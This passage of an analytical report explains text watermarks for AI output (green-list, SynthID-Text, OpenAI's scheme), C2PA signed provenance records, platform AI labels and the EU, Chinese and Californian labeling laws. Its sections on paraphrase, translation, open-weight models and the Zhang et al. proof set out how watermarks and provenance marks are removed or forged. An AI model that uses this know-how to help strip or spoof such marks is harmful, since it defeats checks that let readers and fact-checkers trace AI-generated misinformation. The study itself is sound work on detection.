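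Finding a watermark means that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words. It doesn't show whether the document is true.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Before the model chooses each token, the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the previous token and a secret key through a fixed formula. The result looks like a random number but is always the same for that token and key.
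2. It uses the number to split the model's whole vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. The model picks a token using these probabilities, and the next token gets a new split.

In one of the paper's settings, the bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the bonus raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. The bonus has much less effect when one word is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and is red, its probability falls to 93% at worst.

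The test doesn't need the language model. Software with the key recreates the split at each position and counts how many tokens are green. It then calculates

*z* = (green count − *gT*) / √(*T* × *g* × (1 − *g*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the green share of the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the lists should hit green about *gT* times by luck. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* measures how far the text is from what luck would produce.

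Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. By chance, about 50 of the tokens would be green, give or take 6. If 80 are green, *z* is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which only about 3 in 100,000 human texts should exceed. If someone rewrites the text and 58 green tokens remain, *z* falls to about 1.3. Roughly one human text in ten would score that high, so the score is too weak to show that the text was watermarked.

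A longer document could still have a detectable watermark after the same rewriting. In the next table, the green share is always 40% (80 of 200) before rewriting and 29% (58 of 200) after it, and only the length changes.

| Tokens | *z* before rewriting | *z* after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 800 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 15.5 | 4.1 |

A text of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words long, since a token averages about three-quarters of a word. Many fake papers and reports are longer, but the Facebook captions advertising them are much shorter.

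In the original tests, which used a small model from 2022, the software detected 98.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens. Most of the texts it missed were passages where the model reproduced memorized text, which left no real choice of words.

### SynthID-Text

The green list has a drawback for a company with paying customers, because it makes the model favor some words over others that it would otherwise have considered just as good. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a paper in *Nature*, presented Google's alternative, SynthID-Text. It picks each token through a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works like this:

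1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to get a random-looking number.
2. From that number, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. It draws eight candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
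5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

To test a text, the software recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat more. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which software can compute without drawing a billion candidates.

The tournament doesn't favor any word in the long run. Suppose the model gives a word probability *p*. In a single match, both candidates are that word with probability *p*², and exactly one is with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all possible keys, the word wins half of those mixed matches. Its chance of winning is therefore

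*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × ½ = *p*,

the same as without a watermark.

The same reasoning shows why predictable text is hard to mark. If two words are equally likely, half of the matches are between different words, and the winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of all matches instead of 50%. If one word is nearly certain, most matches are between two copies of that word, and the share stays at about 50%.

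Google tested the effect on quality by sending some Gemini users' questions to a watermarked model and the same number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could easily be chance. A thumbs-up is a crude measure, but in a smaller test, people who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no preference either. The watermark also slowed one test model by only 0.57%. The live test is good evidence that companies can watermark text without annoying users, but it doesn't show how often the watermark survives after people edit and repost the text.

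### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it gave users watermarked text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed an early version in 2022. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that the company confirmed in August 2024 that it had a watermark detector, after *The Wall Street Journal* wrote about it.

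OpenAI gave several reasons for not releasing its text watermark. The watermark survived small changes, including some paraphrasing, but not translation or rewriting by another model, so getting around it was "trivial". Even a low false positive rate could produce many wrong flags across a large volume of text. The company also worried about stigmatizing people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. The flag would be correct in their case, but readers might still draw the wrong conclusion from it. This differs from the problem with some detectors, which wrongly flag text that non-native writers wrote themselves.

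OpenAI changed its position on text watermarking in October 2026 because of the EU's AI Act. Its new watermark, textGrain, is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Developers anywhere can switch it on for certain models. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but the announcement has no figures for that comparison. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

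### Who marks text and who can check it

Google announced its text watermark for Gemini in May 2024, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. It made the tool available to other developers that October (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Developers who have the tool still need Google's key to find the watermark in Gemini's text.

Claude now also uses a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though some older ones may not mark text reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

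| Company | Text it marks by default | Who can test text | Public test for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's responses | Selected testers, when it opened a portal in 2025 | Yes, through Gemini |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations, including media and fact-checkers | Yes, for signed file records |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organizations | Yes, through a web page |

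Ordinary readers mostly lack access to effective detection tools. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no such tools.

The companies have some reason to restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI says its detector can miss watermarks and raise false alarms, and people could use a false alarm against a student or an employee. A detector open to anyone would also let a forger keep revising a text until it passed. But under these restrictions, the person who first sees a suspicious document on Facebook can't test it and has to rely on a fact-checker who has access.

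Each company's key detects only that company's watermark. A reporter who doesn't know which model wrote a document would need access to all three detectors, and three negative results wouldn't rule out a fourth company's model.

### Short and predictable text

OpenAI reports that its detector finds the watermark more reliably in longer passages. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

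The EU's code of practice for marking AI content doesn't require a watermark on free-form text under 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal. Most Facebook captions are shorter than that, but the food-delivery post's 586 words come to nearly 800 tokens. That is long enough for a good chance of detection if the poster had used a watermarked model and hadn't edited the text.

Factual writing carries less of a watermark than chatty writing because it leaves the model fewer words to choose from. In Anthropic's example, the only correct word after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*" is "Mathematica". A report of a fake clinical trial is probably easier to watermark than an accurate summary of a real one, since the model can invent any sample size or side effect. Nobody seems to have tested this on pseudo-expert documents.

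Watermarking may also get harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

Designers can put a stronger watermark in predictable text, but this lowers the quality of the writing. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) discusses a method for marking translations that made detection nearly perfect but lowered a standard quality score by about 6% and produced some noticeably awkward word choices.

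### Paraphrase and translation

Editing makes a watermark harder to detect than short length does. OpenAI's detection rate drops to 17% after a quarter of the words change. A person adapting a chatbot's draft could easily change that much without trying to hide anything.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports even worse results. Its version of SynthID-Text detected only 20% of watermarked texts (59) before any rewriting, and 58 of those lost the watermark when software paraphrased them. The green-list method detected 30% before paraphrasing and none of those afterward. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 5.4% of human-written texts.

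These figures probably don't apply to Gemini or Claude. The study used SynthID-Text as set up in an open-source toolkit, and its detector missed 80% of unedited watermarked text, which makes it much weaker than the one OpenAI describes. The paper also cites a separate 2025 test in which SynthID-Text still caught about 50% of texts after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. Even those rates would be too low to rule out a watermark when the detector finds none.

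Translation matters particularly for the page networks, which run the same stories in several languages. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude generated every word, but if a program that doesn't watermark its output translates Claude's English draft into Dutch, most of the watermark is lost.

Longer texts partly solve the problem of paraphrasing, because paraphrasers tend to leave short runs of the original wording in place, and these add up. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, the designers of the green list had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. They could still detect the watermark after 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested a watermark for a different kind of language model. Paraphrasing the text or translating it back and forth also weakened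 that signal, but more text brought some of it back.

The 800-token result is encouraging for anyone testing a full paper or report, but it dates from 2023, and today's models can rewrite a text more thoroughly while keeping it readable. *VOW* (2026), which describes a system that lets outsiders verify a detector's answer, tested paraphrasing by a recent model and concluded that a positive result is reliable only for relatively intact text.

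Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but not if another model did. In either case, the rewritten text may still cite a trial that was made up.

### Whether a watermark can withstand a determined forger

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no design can solve this problem completely. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

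- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The proof describes an attacker who makes one small change after another and keeps only those that don't lower the quality. These changes gradually move the text through the set of good responses. If the detector has a low false positive rate, only a small part of that set can count as watermarked, so the text will almost certainly end up outside that part. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which watermarking method the company uses.

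Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks in the output of Llama 2, an open-weight model. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

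The argument depends on whether its assumptions are realistic. The first concerns judging quality, which should get easier as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognize one. The second fails when a request has only one good answer, but such a request leaves no room for a watermark anyway. A highly technical document might be harder to attack, because a small change can introduce an error that the attacker's software doesn't detect.

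That difficulty protects honest documents more than fake ones. The attack only has to preserve the text's quality, not its meaning. A researcher hiding her use of Claude still needs the text to report her results correctly, but someone inventing a cancer trial can let the number of patients change from 120 to 140, since neither figure is true.

Zhang and colleagues say that, despite the proof, weaker watermarks can still catch copied text and make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. But if a post costs BeeUp about 26 cents, as estimated earlier, having a second model reword it would probably add very little to that cost.

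### Forged and misleading marks

An attacker may also want to add a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called "spoofing", among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. Someone who learns enough about the pattern could produce text that carries it, to make a human document look machine-written or to falsely attribute text to a particular company's model. A company might do this to discredit a genuine leak.

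A genuine document can also acquire a watermark without forgery, if its author has Claude translate or reword it. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark test can't tell text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading is less of a risk, because Claude usually changes too few words for the test to detect. Watermark tests are therefore less likely to flag lightly edited human work than detectors such as Pangram, which flagged most of the polished abstracts in the test by Karr and colleagues.

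### What a missing mark means

OpenAI's figures can go into the formula for the share of flags that are correct. Suppose half the documents in a batch are watermarked ChatGPT texts, and the false positive rate is 1% throughout.

| Condition of the ChatGPT texts | Chance that a flagged document is from ChatGPT | Chance that an unflagged document is from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited (80% detected) | 99% | 17% |
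| A quarter of the words changed (17% detected) | 94% | 46% |

If a text has been edited, a detected watermark is still strong evidence that AI wrote it, but a missing one lowers the chance only from 50% to 46%. In practice, a missing watermark is even weaker evidence, because the writer may have used another company's model.

At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 out of a million human-written posts. The threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest would reduce that to about 30, but the detector would miss more watermarked posts.

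### Which producers would leave a mark

For most of the documents discussed so far, nobody knows which model wrote the text. The available clues suggest that watermarks would have helped in only a few cases.

BeeUp's employees work in Hanoi, so if they use ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't watermark their text by default, even though its readers are in Belgium and the Netherlands. OpenAI would watermark text from the couple in Groningen because they are in the EU. Claude's watermark would apply to text from both the employees and the couple.

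The backdated papers on Zenodo are a better case for watermarks. Claude models tended to use the name Elena Vasquez, and a Claude watermark in a paper dated 2021 would prove that the date or the text was false. But the papers went online mainly in March and April 2026, and Anthropic didn't announce its watermark until that August. Watermarks can't be added to text already in circulation, so this method will be more useful for future documents than for existing ones.

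The climate paper names Grok 3 as its first author, so a watermark would have confirmed the byline without revealing the problems in the carbon figures.

### Open-weight models

A forger who wants to avoid watermarks can use an open-weight model. SynthID-Text and the green list both work in the software that picks each token, not in the model's parameters, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but a forger doesn't need the latest model to write a convincing fake report, since ChatGPT could already produce a passable fake clinical trial in 2023.

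Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can add watermarks. But having many hosts makes detection harder, as Hof (2026) describes in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*. If 100 companies host the same model, each with its own key, a reader has to check one post with 100 separate detectors.

Asking all of them would also raise the chance of a false flag. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, a human-written post has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A shared checking service would save readers from asking each company, but it would need a much stricter threshold. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per detector, the chance falls to 0.3%.

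Watermarks mostly catch people who don't bother to avoid them, but there are many such people. Haider and colleagues found 139 papers whose authors had left ChatGPT's stock phrases in the text, and anyone that careless is unlikely to remove a watermark they can't see.

### Why images were easier

Google's watermark for images and video helped expose two of the fakes described earlier: the employee badge sent to Platformer and the fake doctor's cancer video found by Maldita.es. No text watermark helped in either case.

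Part of the explanation is technical. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) explains that digital images contain a lot of noise that people can't see, while almost any change to a sentence is visible. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million color values, and software can alter many of them slightly. A 400-token article has only 400 word choices, many of them forced. An image watermark can therefore repeat its signal many times and survive some cropping or compression. However, the attack by Zhang and colleagues also worked on two image watermarks.

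People are also more likely to edit generated text than generated images, because anyone can reword a paragraph but editing a photograph takes skill. A forger who gets a good picture from an image generator tends to post it as it is.

Access also made a large difference, since anyone can check a picture by uploading it to Gemini, without applying first. OpenAI offers a public checker for images and audio made with its tools. In January 2026, when Casey Newton received the whistleblower's 18-page report, Claude and ChatGPT weren't marking text. If the poster had written the report with Gemini, it might have carried a watermark, but Newton had no comparable way to check for one.

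The badge result was ambiguous on its own. Gemini's answer was that Google AI had "edited or generated" most or all of the picture, but the poster had said the name was blurred out, and using a Google tool to hide the name on a real badge might have produced a similar answer. Uber's statement that no such badges exist removed the doubt.

Newton would have learned less from even a perfect text watermark than from the badge. A photograph of an employee badge is supposed to show a physical object, so evidence that AI generated it destroys its value. The same is true of a video of a doctor who is supposed to be a real person. A watermark in the AllocNet-T report, like a detector's flag, would not have shown whether the report's claims were true.

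## Signed records of origin, AI labels and the laws behind them

Unlike a watermark, which can connect a text to one company's model, a signed record of origin can show who published the text and who changed it afterward. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members and calls the records Content Credentials.

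Social platforms read these records to decide which posts get an AI label, a notice that AI made or altered the content. In the European Union, some publishers now have to label AI-written text themselves.

### How software signs and checks a file

Suppose a hospital publishes a PDF guide to a new drug. In outline, the system that C2PA (2025) describes works like this:

1. The hospital's software runs the file through a formula that produces a short code called a hash. Changing a dose in the guide from 10 to 100 milligrams would produce a completely different hash.
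2. The software records the hash along with statements about the file's history, such as "created" or "edited".
3. It ties these statements together in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority shows whose key it is.
4. An independent service can add a time stamp, which shows that the file existed by that moment.
5. A reader's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. It then checks the signature with a public key that matches the secret one, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

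If someone later edits the guide in compatible software, the new version gets its own record, which lists the old version as an "ingredient". A reader can then trace the file's history as far back as the programs recorded it.

The time stamp would help against backdated papers like those on Zenodo, because nobody uploading a paper in 2026 could get a trusted time stamp from 2021.

### What a valid signature proves

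A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer held a particular key. C2PA states that its credentials don't indicate whether the recorded information is true. Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper on the measles vaccine, for example, could have carried a valid signature from *The Lancet*.

The signature often doesn't identify the author either. According to the C2PA specification, the standard's own trust list has been for certificates issued to hardware and software since January 2024. The specification also removed its earlier fields for identified people. A valid record on a fake clinical trial might therefore show only which program produced the PDF. A separate add-on lets people and organizations attach their identity, but the reader has to decide whether to trust whoever confirmed it.

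Signing devices can also be flawed. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a user found that one model could be made to sign a picture it had not taken.

### Copies, screenshots and missing records

A record is easy to lose. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or damage credentials when they resize or compress an upload.

| What happens to the document | What happens to its record |
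|---|---|
| Someone forwards the file unchanged | It still verifies |
| Someone changes one number | The check fails |
| A platform compresses an image | The record usually disappears or no longer matches |
| Someone takes a screenshot | The screenshot has no record |
| Someone retypes or paraphrases the text | The new text has no record |

The publisher can partly remedy the third and fourth cases by keeping a copy of the record in a database and adding an invisible watermark to the image that links to that copy. Software can also search the database for similar-looking images, but C2PA recommends that a person review those matches because they are approximate.

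Plain text is harder to attach a record to, since a Facebook caption has no file to store it in. In December 2025 the standard added a method that turns each byte of the record into an invisible character in the text, so the record is copied along with it. A 4,000-byte record would add 4,000 invisible characters to a post. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for those characters.

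It also offers little protection against a forger, who can delete the characters with a simple program. An honest reader who copies only one paragraph of a signed article will probably lose the record or get a failed check. A website can store an article's record in the page's code, which readers don't copy when they select the text.

### Marking machines or vouching for experts

Watermarks and AI labels are meant to identify machine-written text. The alternative is to authenticate genuine expert work and treat everything else with ordinary caution. This has a practical advantage because it relies on hospitals, journals and universities, which want readers to recognize their work. Marking machine text works only if forgers choose tools that add the marks.

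Much of what a signed record of origin requires already exists. Institutions have been able to sign PDFs since 2000. Publishers register articles with Crossref, and ORCID offers researchers a free identifier that connects them to their publications. Anyone can register with ORCID, so having an identifier proves little. An entry that a university or publisher added to the researcher's record is much better evidence than one the researcher added.

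Few expert documents carry a signature that a reader can check, so a missing signature means little. If half of a batch of documents are fake, and no fake but only a few of the genuine documents have a recognized institution's signature, then an unsigned document is only slightly more likely to be fake than genuine.

| Share of genuine documents that are signed | Chance that an unsigned document is fake |
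|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% |

At 5% adoption, a missing signature barely changes the odds that a document is genuine. A signature, when present, is useful at any adoption rate because it rules out a forger who has copied a hospital's name and logo. The cancer poster in *FVH-Bench* would fail this check if the reader knew that the hospital signs its posters.

Relying on institutions also disadvantages people without their backing. Independent researchers may have nobody to vouch for them, and a whistleblower can't ask an employer to sign a leak. Signatures would not have helped Casey Newton judge the food-delivery report, because a genuine leak would also have been unsigned.

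### What platforms say they label

Most large platforms have some policy on AI content, but few of the policies are about text. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public rules of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had rules on AI-generated content, and 25 of those 27 applied their existing rules on matters such as impersonation and misleading information to such content.

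Eighteen platforms have a policy on disclosing or labeling AI content. Fourteen of them have rules or recommendations for users who post it, and the other four only describe labels the platform adds itself. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Vimeo typically require disclosure only when content looks realistic, a test meant for pictures, sound and video. TikTok's definition of AI-generated content mentions images, video and audio but not text. A Facebook page could therefore post a machine-written article under an invented cardiologist's name without breaking these disclosure rules, though it might break the rules on impersonation.

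Platforms built around writing are stricter. Medium requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and doesn't recommend fully AI-generated articles to a wider audience. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-generated answers, and Yelp bans AI-written reviews.

Thirteen platforms say they add labels automatically. Nine say they look for signals such as Content Credentials or watermarks, and five use software that analyzes the content itself. Only Pinterest and Vimeo describe a way to appeal a mistaken label. These figures reflect what platforms said in mid-2025, and Gao and colleagues caution that practice may differ.

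### How often the labels appear

In two 2025 tests, platforms usually failed to tell viewers that content was AI-generated. The newsletter Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated images and videos to several large platforms, and only about 30% received a label. In October, *The Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video containing Content Credentials on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a notice in the video's description.

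These tests came before the EU's rules took effect, and neither covered text. They show that a platform can support the C2PA standard and still fail to pass its information on to users.

When a platform labels only some AI-generated posts, readers may assume that every unlabeled post comes from a person. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of those, or 6 posts. Of the 94 unlabeled posts, 14 are still AI-generated. That is about 15%, compared with 20% before labeling.

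### What labels do to belief and sharing

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain rated headlines with and without an AI label. The label lowered both perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label.

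The second experiment tested why participants were skeptical by explaining the label in different ways. The main reason was that they assumed AI had produced the whole article without supervision. A label that covers everything from corrected grammar to an invented trial will therefore penalize some honest authors for something they didn't do.

In Toff and Simon's *"Or they could just not use it?"* (2023), a sample of 1,483 Americans also trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate. Listing the sources used to generate the article counteracted the loss of trust. This could help honest publishers, but it could also help pseudo-expert documents, which usually have reference lists too.

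Labels seem to work less well against arguments. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, with no significant difference between the groups. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it.

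Both sets of results can be right, because readers have to take a headline's claim on trust but can judge an argument by its reasons, whoever wrote it. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have made the label more flattering than a platform's label would be. A fake medical paper contains both arguments and facts that readers can't check, and nobody seems to have tested a label on one.

An AI label can even serve as an advertisement, as the byline did for the climate paper credited to Grok 3.

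### Trust in what has no label

The clearest evidence that labels can raise trust in unlabeled content comes from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines but not others. Participants were willing to share 16% of the false headlines with a warning and 36% of those without one, compared with 30% in a control group that saw no warnings. Some people apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

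These warnings marked stories as false, so an AI label may have a smaller effect. The risk is still real for text, because detectors and watermarks miss much of what is AI-written.

Platforms have published little field evidence on AI labels. The nearest comparison is with Community Notes on X. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. This effect is much larger than the AI-label experiments would suggest, probably because a note tells readers why they shouldn't believe the claim. However, many people have already seen the post by the time a note appears.

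In tests for the EU's new AI icons, people noticed and understood icons with a written word, such as "modified", significantly better than icons with only a symbol. The tests measured whether the icons were clear, not whether they changed what people believed.

### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits responsibility between *providers*, the companies that offer AI systems, and *deployers*, the people and organizations that use them for professional purposes. Providers must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated, and deployers must tell readers when certain kinds of content they publish are AI-generated. Both duties cover text.

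They have applied since August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. That grace period has just ended.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply with the law. It adds no duties beyond the law, but it gives companies that sign it an easier way to show that they comply. As of November 18, the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories had 266 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not on it. Providers that don't sign still have to meet the law's requirements in some other way.

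The code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark because no single technique yet meets all the law's standards, according to Tech Policy Press. The press-technology body IPTC (2026) says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Free-form text, which can't carry metadata, needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. Fact-checkers would no longer need to try each company's detector. The code guarantees fact-checkers and the media free access, with no limit on volume.

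Open-source AI systems aren't exempt from Article 50. But the article covers AI systems, not models alone, so a company that releases only a model's parameters doesn't have to mark text that other people generate with them.

### Which texts publishers must label

A deployer has to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, science and consumer safety. One example is a lifestyle website's article comparing the effects of diets on a disease, which is close to what many of the fake doctors publish. The rule doesn't normally cover advertisements and product descriptions unless they make health claims. It also doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary if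 only the person who asked for it can see it.

The main exception has two conditions. First, a person with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance of the text, or an editor must have had real control over it. Second, a person or organization must hold legal responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system check the article doesn't count. The responsible person or organization must also publish its name and contact details.

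This exception is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI to summarize its own article, but a dishonest publisher could falsely claim it. Freshfields notes that signatories of the code don't have to record each review, so an investigator may struggle to prove that no review took place. A content farm could invent an editor as easily as it invents a cardiologist, though a named editor with an address would at least give the investigator someone to look for.

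Someone using AI for a purely personal, non-professional purpose has no duty to label the output. Under the guidelines, regular earnings make an activity professional, so a page that earns regular income from advertising or supplement sales is not exempt. The person behind the food-delivery hoax might be exempt if it really was a prank. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

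### Whether the law reaches a content farm

On paper, the EU rule applies to BeeUp. It binds a company outside the EU if the company expects people in the EU to read its AI-generated text, and BeeUp chose the Netherlands as a market. BeeUp's celebrity gossip may not count as a matter of public interest, but its stories about Dutch politics would. The company could hardly claim the exception for human review, since its chief executive said that nobody checked the posts.

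Article 50 doesn't require a platform like Facebook to label posts if it only distributes other people's content, because the European Commission says such a platform is not a deployer. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, and the Digital Services Act may impose separate duties.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is *lower* for small and medium-sized companies. A content farm with a turnover of €500,000 could so be fined at most €15,000 at a time, about one month of the staff costs assumed earlier for BeeUp. Anyone can file a complaint with the responsible national authority, but it would be difficult to collect even €15,000 from a company in Hanoi.

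The rule doesn't apply to text published before August 2, 2026, so it doesn't cover most of the documents discussed so far. Text written before that date but first published after it still needs a label.

### China and California

According to Gao and colleagues, China is the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on all types of AI-generated content shared publicly online. The rules took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must add a visible notice to text, for example at the beginning or end, and a hidden label to file metadata.

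China also places duties on platforms, which is the biggest difference from Article 50. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user declares AI use, it must say that the content may be AI-generated. If it finds neither a label nor a declaration but detects signs of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

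An AI service can leave off the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling the content and the service keeps a record for at least six months. The measures would cover a vendor like the one Liu and colleagues hired, but not a Vietnamese company posting on Facebook.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects them. The act does not cover text. An amendment passed in October 2025 delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

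| Law | Is text covered? | Who is bound? | Main exemptions | Would it reach a content farm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes | AI providers and professional users | Reviewed text, personal use, standard editing | Yes, but enforcement abroad is hard |
| China, labeling measures | Yes | AI services, platforms and users | Visible label, if the user takes responsibility | Yes, on Chinese platforms |
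| California, AI Transparency Act | No | Large AI providers, with platforms to follow | Smaller providers, some games and films | Not for its articles |

California's law could help readers judge the pictures in a false article. From January 1, 2027, its amendment requires large platforms to show users any origin data they find in a file and forbids them from knowingly removing it. If platforms comply, readers may learn that a portrait of the supposed doctor was made with AI, even if nothing marks the article's text as AI-written.
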